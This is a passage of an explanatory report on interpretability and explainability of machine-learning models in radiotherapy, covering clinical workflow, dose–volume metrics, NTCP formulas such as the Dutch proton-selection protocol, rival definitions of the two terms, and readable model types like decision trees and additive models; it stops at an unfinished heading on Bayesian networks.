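# Interpretability and explainability in clinical machine learning, with examples from radiotherapy

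## Machine learning in radiotherapy planning

Radiotherapy treats cancer with ionising radiation, usually X-ray beams aimed at the tumour from outside the body. Planning a course of treatment involves a lot of work with images and numbers, and hospitals now give part of that work to machine-learning models, which are computer programs that learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Some of these models are interpretable, meaning that a person can read the model itself and follow how it turns an input into an output. Others are black boxes, which are too complex to read, so a separate method is needed to explain afterwards why they gave a particular output. A black box is explainable if its behaviour can be explained in this way.

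Doctors, physicists and planners use the models' outputs, and few of them are programmers. Each is responsible for a particular step of the treatment, and what they need to know about a model depends on the step at which they use it.

### One patient's treatment

A radiation oncologist, a doctor who treats cancer with radiation, might examine a 64-year-old man with a lung tumour that surgeons cannot remove, then write a prescription. The prescription specifies the part of the body to treat, the technique, the total dose and the number of sessions, called fractions. For a tumour like his, 30 fractions over six weeks is common. The beams have to cross healthy tissue to reach the tumour, and spreading out the dose gives that tissue time to repair itself.

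Hospitals divide up the rest of the work differently. *Medical Physics Practice Guideline (MPPG) 11.a* (Xia, Sintay and colleagues, 2021) sets out the American Association of Physicists in Medicine's minimum standard for the United States. Under that standard, the man's treatment runs roughly as follows.

Radiation therapists, the staff who position patients and run the treatment machines, first take a CT scan of the patient in the position he will hold at every treatment session, called a fraction. They check his identity, consent form and the side of the body to be treated. The scan is a three-dimensional grid of small boxes called voxels, each with a number for how strongly the tissue there absorbs X-rays.

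The next step is contouring, which means outlining, slice by slice, what the beams should hit and what they should miss. The oncologist draws the visible tumour, then a larger volume that includes tissue where cancer cells have probably spread unseen and, in the lung, an allowance for breathing. A final margin for small positioning errors gives the planning target volume, the region that the prescribed dose has to cover. The organs at risk are the nearby healthy organs that the treatment should spare, here the lungs, heart, oesophagus and spinal cord. The oncologist may leave these organs and the final margin to the planner, with written instructions, but must review and approve every contour before approving a plan.

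The planner is usually a medical physicist or a dosimetrist, a specialist in designing dose distributions. The planner uses planning software to choose beam directions and run an optimiser, which adjusts the shape and strength of the beams until the computed dose meets the oncologist's goals or comes as close as possible. The goals often conflict, since a beam that covers the edge of the tumour also covers the lung beside it. If no plan meets every goal, the planner and the oncologist agree on a compromise and record it. The oncologist approves the final plan and has final responsibility for its quality.

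For quality assurance, a physicist then checks before the first fraction that the plan uses the right scan and matches the prescription, and that the machine can deliver it. The physicist also compares the planned dose with a second, independent calculation, which should differ by less than 5%, and then approves the plan as well. Some hospitals use software to enforce these approvals. *Using failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to generate an initial plan* describes a department where the system blocks treatment until the oncologist has approved the prescription and both the oncologist and the physicist have approved the plan.

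The therapists then deliberately repeat some of the physicist's checks, including one on the isocentre, the point in the body around which the machine turns its beams. Xia and colleagues cite a US register of radiotherapy incidents in which 15% of the reported events involved a wrong isocentre. At each fraction the therapists position the man and take images to align him, and the oncologist reviews those images. A physicist checks his chart at least once every five fractions and again within five working days of the last fraction.

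The oncologist then follows the patient for years, watching for the tumour's return and for side effects. The most worrying side effect for this patient is radiation pneumonitis, an inflammation of the lung that causes cough and breathlessness and can be fatal. It typically appears weeks or months after treatment, too late to change the plan.

### How clinicians measure dose

The unit of absorbed dose is the gray (Gy), one joule of energy per kilogram of tissue. The man's prescription might be 60 Gy, given as 2 Gy in each of his 30 fractions. The planning software computes a dose for every voxel, which is too many numbers to read one by one, so clinicians view the dose as lines or colours drawn over the scan and summarise it in a graph for each organ.

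In a dose–volume histogram, the horizontal axis is dose, and the height of the curve at any dose is the share of the organ or target that receives at least that much. Every curve starts at 100%, because the whole volume receives at least zero dose, and falls from there. The planner wants the target's curve to stay high until the prescribed dose and then drop steeply, and the curve for an organ at risk to drop early.

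Two numbers summarise the lungs' curve. The mean lung dose is the average over all lung voxels. V20 is the share of the lung receiving at least 20 Gy, which is the height of the curve at 20 Gy. Suppose four equal parts of the lung receive 2, 6, 18 and 34 Gy. The mean is 15 Gy, and V20 is 25% because one part in four reaches 20 Gy. If all four parts received 15 Gy, the mean would be the same but V20 would be zero. Each number leaves out information that the curve contains. The curve itself shows how much of the organ receives a given dose, but not which part.

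Planners use these numbers because they correlate with harm. A 2026 review, *Advances in Radiation Therapy for Unresectable Locally Advanced Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer*, reports that Tsujino and colleagues found pneumonitis of grade 2 or worse in 8.7% of patients whose V20 was below 20%. The rate was 18.3% for a V20 of 21 to 25%, 51% for 26 to 30%, and 85% above 31%. Current guidelines advise keeping V20 below 30% where possible, but on those figures a plan just under the limit still carries a high risk. The limit is also not a natural boundary. *Radiation Dose-Volume Effects in the Lung* (Marks, Bentzen and colleagues, 2010) reviewed the published data and found that pneumonitis is related to many dose measures, with no evident threshold in any of them.

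### What a trained model is

The risk of a side effect rises gradually with dose, so a clinician may want an estimate of that risk for a particular patient and plan instead of a pass or a fail. This estimate is called the normal tissue complication probability (NTCP). Clinicians need a model to compute it.

A machine learning model is a function, *y* = *f*(*x*). The input *x* may be a few measurements or a whole scan. The output *y* may be a probability, a label for each voxel ("heart" or "not heart"), or a dose for each voxel. The function contains adjustable numbers called parameters. To train the model, developers collect past cases with both the input and the correct output, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters until the model's outputs differ as little as possible from the recorded ones. The parameters then usually stay fixed when the clinic applies the model to new patients. Barragán-Montero,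 Bibal and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a safe and efficient clinical implementation of machine learning*, stress that this is essentially the procedure statisticians have long used to fit a line through points. The main change is in the size and shape of the function.

At the small end, the whole model fits on one line. *Pre-radiotherapy FDG PET predicts radiation pneumonitis in lung cancer* gives a formula, fitted to 100 patients, for the probability *p* of pneumonitis of grade 2 or worse:

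$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = -6.1 + 0.40\,u + 0.79\,a + 0.09\,V_{30}$$

Here *u* is a scaled measure of sugar uptake on a PET scan taken before treatment, *a* is the patient's age, standardised so that 64 is zero, and V30 is the percentage of the lung receiving at least 30 Gy. The first equation only converts *z*, which can be any number, to a value between 0 and 1. The intercept and the three coefficients are the parameters.

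The age term is zero for the 64-year-old man. If his scaled uptake is 8 and his plan gives a V30 of 20%, then *z* is −6.1 + 3.2 + 1.8 = −1.1, and the predicted risk is 25%. A plan with a V30 of 30% would raise *z* to −0.2 and the risk to 45%. Anyone with a calculator can repeat this and see which term changed the result. The most widely used NTCP model for pneumonitis is about as small. Marks and colleagues describe it as having three parameters: the dose at which the risk reaches 50%, the steepness of the rise, and an exponent for the effect of volume. When the exponent equals 1, the model uses only the mean lung dose from the histogram.

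At the other end of the scale, a dose-prediction network takes the patient's scan with the contours and predicts a dose for every voxel, as an estimate of what a good plan for this anatomy would look like. The network is a long chain of layers, each of which computes weighted sums of its inputs, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the results on. Barragán-Montero and colleagues cite a comparison of such networks for head and neck cancer in which the models had between 3 and 40 million trainable parameters.

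The developers of such a network can print out every weight, but no single weight stands for age or lung volume in the way that 0.79 and 0.09 do in the formula, and no person can trace millions of multiplications to find out why the dose near the spinal cord came out low. The same authors say that, in common usage, a black box is a system whose inner workings are unknown or highly complex. A commercial product may fit this definition because the vendor does not publish the model, while a large network fits it because of its complexity, even when everything about it is public. A linear formula with a vast number of terms is hard to understand for the same reason.

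### What clinics use in 2026

Machine learning has advanced furthest in contouring, the outlining of tumours or organs at risk. In the UK, 81% of cancer centres used artificial intelligence for contouring in 2025, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *2025 clinical oncology workforce census report*, published in June 2026. The figure is reliable because every centre in the country responded. Use has also risen fast, as the college's accompanying statement, *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR*, puts the share of centres using AI for any purpose a year earlier at 63%. Of the centres with contouring tools, 76% reported a lighter workload, even though an oncologist still has to check the contours. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in radiation oncology* (2026), a review of the field, notes that the software can fail on unusual anatomy or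 poor images and occasionally places an organ in the wrong part of the body.

Adoption in planning is further behind and uneven. Clinics have for years used commercial systems that predict an achievable dose–volume histogram from earlier patients' plans, but according to the review, the newer deep-learning methods mostly remain in the large academic centres that built them. There are exceptions in throat and rectal cancer. *Quality assurance for deep learning-based proton therapy planning in routine clinical use* describes a system that plans throat cancer treatments outside any trial. In *Implementation of intelligent All‐in‐one technology in rectal cancer radiotherapy*, Zhai reports that about 81% of automatic plans in everyday practice met clinical standards with no manual change. In earlier prospective studies of prostate, breast and throat cancer, 86 or 87% of plans were acceptable,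 though in the breast study this was after manual adjustment. These are good results for a task that can take a planner hours or days, but someone still has to identify the unacceptable plans, which were about one in seven in the earlier studies.

In 2025, 35% of UK centres used AI to check plans or for related quality assurance tasks, though 78% of those centres saw no change in workload. Machine learning for predicting outcomes, such as side effects or tumour recurrence, is still largely limited to research. Simple formulas for normal tissue complication probability (NTCP) are long established, but most of the machine-learning models have used only retrospective data, often from a single institution, and few have been tested in a prospective trial.

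A mostly American survey ranks the uses of AI in the same order as the British census. Sohn, Knill and colleagues (2026), in *ROECSG report*, questioned 80 radiotherapy professionals, of whom 68 used AI. Among these users, 88.2% used it for contouring, 23.5% for treatment planning and 14.7% for diagnosis or prognosis. 60.3% said that it automated tasks without influencing clinical judgement, and three people said that it drove decisions. The respondents volunteered through a mailing list and a conference, so the survey probably overestimates AI use in the profession at large, but its ranking of uses is easier to trust.

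### Two questions about an output

Barragán-Montero and colleagues attribute much of the caution about machine learning in clinics to the difficulty of telling whether a model's output is right and why the model gave it. Both concerns appear in the survey by Sohn and colleagues. Of the 42 people who described in their own words what holds AI back, 16 named transparency or explainability, the most common theme, and 13 named validation, the testing of whether a system works.

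Knowing why a model made an error can help staff judge its other outputs. Barragán-Montero and colleagues describe a case in which a model for outlining organs in the chest performed much worse at a hospital that compresses patients' abdomens to limit breathing movement. The model was trained on scans of patients who breathed freely, and compression shifts the organs slightly. A doctor could see that the outlines were wrong, but knowing the cause let the hospital identify which other patients might be affected.

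A clinician can know how a model reached its output without knowing whether the output is right, or the other way round. The pneumonitis formula shows exactly why it predicts 45% for the man with the lung tumour, but not whether 45% is right for him. His own outcome will not settle the question, since a 45% risk is compatible with his developing pneumonitis or not. An oncologist can lay a contouring network's outline of the heart over the scan and see whether it follows the organ, without knowing how the network produced it.

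## The distinction and the conflicting uses of the two words

Most authors who distinguish interpretability from explainability use one word for reading a model and the other for explaining it by another method. They disagree about which word means which, and some authors use the words for something else.

### Reading a model and explaining one

In a review for radiation oncologists, Barragán-Montero and colleagues call a model interpretable if its users can understand it. Explanations, in their usage, are ways to get some insight into a model that is not interpretable. They recommend first asking whether a model is understandable by itself, because if it is, nobody needs a method to explain it. The pneumonitis formula is understandable by itself, but a dose-prediction network is not.

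The review is less consistent about "explainability". In one passage it means the techniques that give insight into a black box, and in another the capacity of a model to be explained, "even if not totally interpretable". These differ because a contouring network may have the capacity if a suitable technique exists, even though nobody at the hospital has applied one. Interpretability also varies with the reader, since a physician may easily follow a model that a dosimetrist finds difficult.

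*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes much the same distinction for machine learning in general. Rudin thinks no single definition of interpretability can serve every field, but developers usually constrain an interpretable model's form so that it is useful to someone or fits what people already know about the subject. In radiotherapy, for example, they might require that the predicted risk of a side effect never falls as the dose rises.

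Rudin writes that an explanation, in common usage, is a separate model that is supposed to replicate most of a black box's behaviour. Barragán-Montero and colleagues use the word more broadly, to include heatmaps computed from a network's own internal values. Under Rudin's definition, a clinic with an explained black box has two models, which may disagree. Rudin therefore argues for using interpretable models in high-stakes decisions, and would rather call the second model's output a "summary of predictions" than an explanation.

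### Other definitions in oncology

Radiotherapy researchers do not all follow this usage. In *Balancing accuracy and interpretability of machine learning approaches*, a review of models that predict treatment outcomes, Luo, Tseng and colleagues (2019) treat explainability as the more demanding property. They define interpretability only loosely, as understanding what a model did, or might have done, with its inputs. An explainable model can also summarise the reasons for its behaviour, gain the trust of its users, or give them insight into the causes of its decisions. Luo and colleagues call interpretability a "necessary first step towards full explainability", so a model may be interpretable without being explainable.

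The pneumonitis formula illustrates the difference between the two usages. Barragán-Montero and colleagues would say that it needs no explanation. By the standard of Luo and colleagues, it is interpretable but perhaps not explainable, because they include causality in explainability. The formula shows that higher sugar uptake on the PET scan raises the predicted risk, but the coefficient does not establish whether the cause of the higher uptake also causes pneumonitis or only tends to occur alongside the cause of pneumonitis.

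Despite this, the two groups sort models in nearly the same way. Luo and colleagues class regression formulas, decision trees and Bayesian networks as interpretable. They class neural networks and random forests (which combine the outputs of many decision trees) as non-interpretable. Barragán-Montero and colleagues also treat neural networks as black boxes almost always, and they describe methods for explaining random forests. The two groups differ in what they call the remedy. Luo and colleagues write of improving the interpretability of non-interpretable models, for instance by drawing a model's results as a chart that clinicians can read. In their usage, a separate method can add interpretability to a model that lacked it.

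*Interpretable and explainable machine learning models in oncology* (Hrinivich, Wang and Wang, 2023), an editorial introducing five articles in *Frontiers in Oncology*, gives another pair of definitions, taken from one of the articles, by Lu and colleagues. Explainability may refer to the ability to describe the elements of a model, and interpretability to the ability to understand the reasoning behind its prediction. By these definitions, a dose-prediction network is explainable, because its developers can describe every layer and what it computes, but not interpretable, because nobody can follow the reasoning from the scan to the dose. Hrinivich and colleagues then mostly set the distinction aside and use a single abbreviation for both properties.

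### Definitions from standards bodies

In *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explainability refers to "a representation of the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation", and interpretability to "the meaning of AI systems' output" in the context of what the system is designed to do. According to NIST, explainability can answer how a system made a decision, while interpretability can answer why it did so and what the decision means to the user.

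Suppose a pneumonitis model displays "45%". As NIST uses the word, interpretability includes the oncologist knowing that this is the patient's chance of pneumonitis of grade 2 or worse, and why it is so high. NIST suggests addressing poor interpretability by describing why the system made a particular prediction. A vendor could attach such a description to a black box, which would then be interpretable in NIST's sense even though people still couldn't follow its inner workings. NIST is revising the framework, so its wording may change.

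ISO and IEC, which issue joint international standards on information technology, have defined explainability at least twice. According to Orange's *Explainability of artificial intelligence systems*, their 2022 standard on AI terminology defines explainability as a system's ability to express the "important factors influencing the AI system results" in a way that people can understand. ITI (2022), a technology industry association, adopted this definition and added that explainability is meant to explain why a system made its decision, without arguing that the decision was the best one. NIST instead uses "interpretability" for the answer to "why".

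In its technical specification on the subject, TS 6254, ISO/IEC (2025) acknowledges "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field and adopts explainability as the umbrella term. It defines explainability as the property that "enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour". According to a note, explainability methods can work by producing explanations or by enabling people to interpret a system. The pneumonitis formula therefore counts as explainable because people can read it.

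The specification uses a narrower term, "intrinsic interpretability", for what Barragán-Montero and colleagues call interpretability. The March draft (ISO/IEC, 2025) defined it as the property of a model that holds its criteria and decision process "in an intelligible way in its structure or content". Access to a model is not enough to make it intrinsically interpretable, and a note to the definition gives a structure of millions of parameters as an example of one that is not usually intelligible. The draft had no entry for "interpretability" alone.

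TS 6254 also uses separate terms for secret and unreadable black boxes. In a closed box, users can obtain only the outputs, while an opaque box lacks intrinsic interpretability. If a vendor sold the pneumonitis formula without its four coefficients, the formula would be a closed box until the vendor published them. Publishing a contouring network's weights would still leave it opaque, so hospitals need to know which problem they have.

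### Whether neural networks already have explanations

*What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) argues that a neural network's outputs have explanations even before anyone supplies them, though the term "black box" can suggest otherwise. Erasmus and colleagues apply four of the best-known accounts of explanation from the philosophy of science to a network already in clinical use. The network has 18 layers and sorts mammograms into four categories of breast density, which is a risk factor for cancer. Its developers trained it on 41,479 images, and in the clinic its category matched the experts' assessment 90% of the time.

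- On the deductive-nomological account, explaining an event means deducing it from particular facts and at least one law. For the mammogram, the facts are the numbers that make up the image. The network's weights and connections serve as the laws, together with the rule that an image goes into the most probable category. The classification then follows by calculation.
- On the inductive-statistical account, an explanation shows that the event was probable. The training procedure and the training images make it probable that the network's classifications are accurate, so this account explains the network's accuracy instead of a particular output.
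- On the causal-mechanical account, an explanation traces the processes and interactions that led to the event. Here these are the operations of each layer on the image and the signals that pass between the nodes.
- On the new mechanist account, an explanation identifies the parts of a mechanism and what they do, from its starting conditions to its end. The parts are nodes and layers, which send and receive signals until the network produces a category.

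None of these accounts limits how long an explanation can be. The pneumonitis formula has four parameters, and anyone can deduce the predicted risk of 25% from these and three facts about the patient and his plan. A dose-prediction network allows the same kind of deduction, but with up to 40 million parameters. Erasmus and colleagues conclude that added complexity never makes a model less explainable, but does make the explanation harder to understand. Understanding also depends on the person. They argue that understanding something requires being able to explain it, but that people can also explain things they do not understand.

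Erasmus and colleagues start their theory of interpretation from this gap. To interpret an explanation that someone finds hard to understand is to produce a more understandable one from it. Interpretability is the ability to do this. One way is to explain fewer outputs. They imagine a network that has learned to return the absolute value of any number, *h*(*x*) = |*x*|. For a person interested only in positive inputs, the simpler rule *f*(*x*) = *x* explains every output that matters. They call this explanation local relative to the original because it covers only a subset of the original's outputs.

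Another way is to approximate. A simpler function *g* stands in for the network *f*, and the two should give similar outputs by some measure, such as the squared difference added up over the inputs of interest:

$$\int_X \bigl(f(x)-g(x)\bigr)^2\,dx$$

LIME and SHAP, two widely used methods for explaining single predictions, combine both ideas by building a simple model that approximates the network near one input. Approximating the whole network is harder. A decision tree can in principle match a network to any desired accuracy, but the trees that match useful networks tend to be very large and may be no easier to understand than the networks themselves.

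Erasmus and colleagues call LIME and SHAP methods of interpretation, whereas nearly everyone else calls them methods of explanation. Barragán-Montero and colleagues, who follow the usual vocabulary, look for ways to explain a model that is not interpretable. Erasmus and colleagues instead look for ways to interpret a model that already has an explanation. They also restate the supposed trade-off between accuracy and explainability, arguing that if highly accurate models are more complex, they are harder to understand but no less explainable.

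Some philosophers would object that an explanation succeeds only if it helps its audience understand, so a list of several million weights explains nothing to an oncologist. Erasmus and colleagues reply that, on most current theories, understanding requires both an explanation and a further condition that depends on the person. An oncologist who doesn't understand may have the explanation but not meet that condition. They admit that their view counts many unsatisfying explanations as explanations, and regard this as partly a drawback of doing science.

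The argument convincingly counters the idea that a network's outputs are inexplicable in principle. It is less useful to a hospital, because the staff cannot obtain the explanation if the vendor keeps the weights secret and could not use it even if the vendor published them. Erasmus and colleagues agree that the practical problem is understanding. Their theory also preserves the more important part of the usual distinction, because the simple function *g*, whether its makers call it an explanation or an interpretation, is still a different function from *f*, the model that produced the output.

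### Telling which sense an author intends

An account of a black box that someone produces after training goes by a different name depending on whose definitions apply.

| Source | Interpretability | Explainability | Name for an account of a black box produced after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barragán-Montero and colleagues | Users can understand the model itself | A model can be explained even if users cannot fully understand it directly | Explanation |
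| Rudin | The model has a constrained form that is useful or fits knowledge of the field | A second model replicates most of a black box's behaviour | Explanation, though "summary of predictions" would be better |
| Luo and colleagues | Users can comprehend what the model did with its inputs | The model also gives reasons, gains trust or shows causes | A way to improve interpretability |
| Hrinivich and colleagues | Users can understand the reasoning behind a prediction | Someone can describe the model's elements | Either word |
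| NIST | The output's meaning, and why the system produced it | How the system works | Depends on whether it answers "how" or "why" |
| ISO/IEC | "Intrinsic" only: the model's decision process is intelligible | An audience can comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour | Post hoc explanation |
| Erasmus and colleagues | Someone can turn an explanation into a more understandable one | An explanation exists, however complex | Interpretation |

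In the rest of this report, both words keep the meanings given at the start. Users can read an interpretable model, while an explainable model is a black box, either secret or too complex to read, that a further method can explain. The account this method produces is a post hoc explanation, which must make sense to a person, so a printout of weights does not count. This usage is close to that of Barragán-Montero and colleagues, with "explainability" reserved for a model's capacity to be explained, not the techniques for explaining it. It helps clinicians separate the model from the explanation, which may misdescribe it.

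When reading other authors, it helps to ignore the word until you know which model made the predictions and what account the authors give of them. The editorial by Hrinivich and colleagues is a good text to practise on, because it applies "interpretable" or "interpretability" to several quite different studies. In one, Luo and colleagues use a Bayesian network to predict liver function after radiotherapy for liver cancer. The network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows with probabilities attached, and human experts help to choose which clinical features go into it. Because the diagram is the model and a clinician can read it, the editorial is using "interpretability" here in the sense adopted above.

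In another of the studies, Jiang and colleagues predict stomach cancer from characteristics such as age, smoking and family history. According to the editorial, they chose decision tree classifiers "to ensure interpretability". The best performer was XGBoost, which adds together the outputs of many trees. A person can read any one of these trees but cannot follow the total, so the model is not interpretable in the way a single small tree would be. The study instead ranks the inputs by importance after training. Barragán-Montero and colleagues list this kind of ranking among the methods for explaining black boxes, so the study is about explainability. The top five inputs agreed with earlier prospective studies, which is reassuring, but the ranking does not show how the model combined them for any one person.

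Grandinetti and colleagues use deep learning to reconstruct MRI scans from incomplete data, guided by an earlier, complete scan of the same patient. The editorial calls their model interpretable, but the model it describes fits neither sense, because users cannot follow how the network produces its output and no further method explains it. "Interpretable" seems to mean only that the user knows the reconstruction draws on this patient's own anatomy instead of a population average.

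## Interpretability: what makes a model readable

The pneumonitis formula is readable and a dose-prediction network is not, but many models fall between the two. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) helps to place them by distinguishing three levels of readability, which concern the model as a whole, its parts and its training.

### Three levels of readability

A model is simulatable if a person can use its inputs and parameters to work through every calculation behind a prediction in a reasonable time. Lipton concedes that "reasonable" is subjective, but human capacity is so limited that people can disagree about it by only a few orders of magnitude. By this standard, no type of model is inherently readable. A linear formula with thousands of terms is not simulatable, and a deep decision tree or a long list of rules can be harder to follow than a small neural network.

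A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation makes sense by itself. For example, a node in a decision tree might represent all patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150. A formula with a thousand familiar measurements may be decomposable even though nobody could simulate it. If a computer has extracted the inputs from an image and no doctor would recognise them, even a formula with three terms may not be decomposable.

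Algorithmic transparency is about the training procedure. Training a linear model provably converges to a single best solution, even on a new dataset, but deep networks have no such guarantee. A clinician reading one prediction rarely needs this level of transparency, but it matters to a hospital that wants to know what to expect when it refits a model to its own patients. Lipton notes that humans meet none of the three standards.

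### A formula that decides who receives protons

Proton beams can spare more healthy tissue than X-ray (photon) beams, but not every centre has the equipment. In the Netherlands, NTCP formulas determine which patients with head and neck cancer qualify for protons. *National Protocol for Model-Based Selection for Proton Therapy* (Langendijk, Hoebers and colleagues, 2021) describes the procedure. Planners make the best photon plan and the best proton plan they can for the same patient, compute the risk of each side effect under both, and subtract one risk from the other.

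A patient qualifies for proton therapy if it lowers the risk of a side effect of grade 2 or worse by at least 10 percentage points. The threshold is 5 points for grade 3 or worse and 2 points for grade 4 or worse. Smaller reductions in the risks of two side effects can also qualify a patient if their sum is large enough. The Dutch health authorities approved the protocol in October 2017, and basic health insurance pays in full for patients who meet it. A 2026 review, *Dose-volume predictors of post-radiation xerostomia in head and neck cancer*, reports that such models are still widely used in the Netherlands.

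One of the formulas predicts dysphagia, or difficulty in swallowing, six months after treatment. Grade 2 or worse means that the patient can eat only soft or puréed food, if that. In the protocol's first version, the probability *p* is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-S}}, \qquad S = -3.303 + 0.024\,O + 0.024\,M + 0.967\,B$$

Here *O* is the mean dose to the oral cavity in Gy, and *M* is the mean dose in Gy to the superior pharyngeal constrictor, the highest of the muscles that squeeze food down the throat. *B* is 1 if the patient already has dysphagia before treatment and 0 otherwise.

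Suppose a woman with throat cancer swallows normally, and her photon and proton plans give the average doses that *Independent validation of a dysphagia dose response model* reports for each treatment.

| | Photon plan | Proton plan |
|---|---|---|
| Mean dose to the oral cavity | 33.2 Gy | 24.1 Gy |
| Mean dose to the superior constrictor | 55.5 Gy | 35.1 Gy |
| Constant | −3.30 | −3.30 |
| Oral cavity term | 0.80 | 0.58 |
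| Constrictor term | 1.33 | 0.84 |
| *S* | −1.17 | −1.88 |
| Predicted risk | 23.6% | 13.2% |

Protons lower her predicted risk by 10.4 points, so she narrowly qualifies. Another 2 Gy to the oral cavity in the proton plan would cut the difference to 9.8 points, and she would no longer qualify on this side effect alone. Anyone with a calculator can work this out in a few minutes, so the formula is simulatable. It is also decomposable, since each coefficient belongs to a named structure or a question the doctor can ask the patient.

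### What the coefficients reveal

*S* falls by 0.71 when she moves from photons to protons, and the terms in the table show that the constrictor muscle accounts for 0.49 of that benefit. A planner who wants to improve her photon plan would therefore look at the muscle first.

A coefficient also has a meaning that doesn't depend on the patient. Raising either dose by 1 Gy adds 0.024 to *S*, which multiplies the odds of dysphagia, *p*/(1 − *p*), by e^0.024, or about 1.024. An extra 10 Gy raises the odds by 27%. Dysphagia before treatment adds as much to *S* as 40 Gy of mean dose to the oral cavity.

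These numbers are not percentage points of risk, because the effect of a given reduction in dose depends on how high the patient's risk already is. If the same woman already had trouble swallowing, her predicted risks would be 44.8% with photons and 28.6% with protons, a difference of 16.2 points instead of 10.4, even though the doses and their coefficients are the same. The difference is larger because the logistic curve is steeper near 50% than near the bottom.

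As with the pneumonitis formula, the coefficients do not establish causes. The protocol's dysphagia formula is a revision of an earlier model with two predictors, the doses to the same muscle and to the supraglottic larynx, the part of the voice box above the vocal cords. When Langendijk and colleagues tested the earlier model on later patients, the muscle's coefficient rose and the larynx's fell almost to zero. The later patients differed from the original ones because their planners had already used the model to reduce both doses. The working group then pooled the two sets of patients, dropped the larynx dose and added the dose to the oral cavity.

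After the second analysis, clinicians had much less reason to take the original formula as evidence that irradiating the larynx causes dysphagia. Organs that lie close together often receive similar doses, so the coefficient for one can partly reflect damage to another. Lipton gives a simpler example of the same problem. In a model of flu risk, the coefficient for vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

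Changing the doses, rather than reading the formula, has provided some evidence that the doses themselves matter. Langendijk and colleagues cite a prospective study in which planners used the original model to guide the optimiser. Fewer patients developed dysphagia, and the observed rates agreed well with the predictions. This supports lowering the doses as a group, but it cannot show how much each organ contributed.

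The formula also does not show whether a 10-point reduction is worth the cost of protons. The Dutch radiation oncology society settled that by agreement in 2016, and Langendijk and colleagues describe the thresholds for combined side effects as arbitrarily chosen. The 10-point threshold is perhaps easier to read than the other numbers that determine this woman's treatment, but harder to justify from data.

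The protocol has since grown. Tambas, van der Laan and colleagues (2022), in *A Decision Support Tool to Optimize Selection*, describe an updated version with four formulas, covering dysphagia and xerostomia (dry mouth) at two levels of severity. Together they use the mean doses to eight organs. In the authors' own group of 151 patients in Groningen, 106 qualified for protons. *A Decision-Making Method for Photon/Proton Selection for Nasopharyngeal Cancer* lists the new coefficients. For a patient with a tumour of the pharynx and no earlier dysphagia, the sum for grade 2 or worse is

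$$S = -4.682 + 0.030\,O + 0.0236\,M_1 + 0.0095\,M_2 + 0.0133\,M_3$$

where *M*₁, *M*₂ and *M*₃ are the mean doses to the upper, middle and lower constrictor muscles. With the average doses from the same validation study, the woman's risk is now 19.9% with photons and 9.6% with protons. The difference is 10.3 points, almost the same as before, but each of the two risks has dropped by about 4 points. Reading the two formulas does not settle which risk is closer to the truth.

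Even the published coefficients can change. *Deep learning NTCP model for late dysphagia after radiotherapy* compares a neural network with the updated formula, after refitting the formula's coefficients to each set of training patients to make the comparison fair.

### Decision trees

A decision tree is a series of questions, each of which leads to another question or to an answer. Suppose that a clinic sorted patients with lung cancer by their risk of pneumonitis, using this invented tree:

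- V20 is above 30%: high risk
- V20 is 30% or below:
  - no existing lung disease: low risk
  - existing lung disease:
    - aged 70 or under: low risk
    - aged over 70: high risk

A clinician can read a prediction by starting at the top of the tree and following the answers down, and can read the whole tree by asking whether the patients at each endpoint, called a leaf, belong together. Unlike the dysphagia formula, a tree can also represent age as mattering only for some patients. In this tree, age does not affect the prediction for patients without lung disease.

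Researchers have used trees like this for decades. Luo and colleagues describe one that sorts lung cancer patients into risk groups for pneumonitis after combined radiotherapy and chemotherapy. The main weakness of such trees is usually accuracy, because each split divides the patients, leaving fewer of them to inform the questions lower down. MediBoost, which Valdes and colleagues developed to sort patients into groups, addresses this by keeping all the patients at every split and weighting them differently, while still producing a single tree. According to Luo and colleagues, it is about as accurate as methods that combine many trees, and Barragán-Montero and colleagues write that experts can easily interpret the groups at its leaves.

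As a decision tree grows, the whole tree becomes hard to read long before the path for a single patient does. A tree with ten levels of yes-or-no questions can have 1,024 leaves, but predicting for one patient requires answering only ten questions. Lipton suggests distinguishing two kinds of simulatability, one based on the size of the model and the other on the work needed for a single prediction.

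Combining trees removes both. Luo and colleagues report that random forests and a boosting method improved prediction of pneumonitis after high-precision radiotherapy for early lung cancer, but were less interpretable.

Trees also do worse than linear formulas on algorithmic transparency. Finding the smallest tree that fits a set of data is NP-hard, which means no efficient method is known. Ordinary software therefore chooses one good question at a time, and a slightly different set of patients can produce a quite different tree.

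### Additive models

The dysphagia formula assumes that each gray adds the same amount to *S*, whether it is the first or the fiftieth. A generalised additive model (GAM) drops this assumption but still adds up one contribution per input:

$$S = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_k(x_k)$$

Each function *f* can be a curve, which the software usually learns from the data. A clinician reads the model from a set of graphs, one per input, by finding the patient's value on each horizontal axis and adding up the heights of the curves at those points. The model remains decomposable because no graph depends on another.

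The updated Dutch formula for xerostomia uses a curve of fixed shape. *Comparing supervised and semi-supervised machine learning approaches in NTCP modeling* lists the formula's predictors, which include the square roots of the doses to the two parotid glands, the largest salivary glands. The curve rises steeply at first and then flattens, so raising the mean dose to one gland from 4 to 9 Gy adds as much to *S* as raising it from 25 to 36 Gy. A planner can see from this that a few grays matter most in a gland receiving little dose, which a single coefficient per gray would not show.

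GAMs become harder to read when their developers add interactions, which let the effect of one input depend on another. Developers can draw an interaction between two inputs as a heatmap, with one input on each axis. Luo and colleagues cite models that use such pairs to predict pneumonia risk and hospital readmission, and report that the pairs improved accuracy. But the number of possible heatmaps grows quickly, from 45 with ten inputs to 1,225 with fifty. The curves for single inputs can also be hard to read if the method doesn't limit their shape, since a developer can use any function as a component, even a neural network.

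### Bayesian networks

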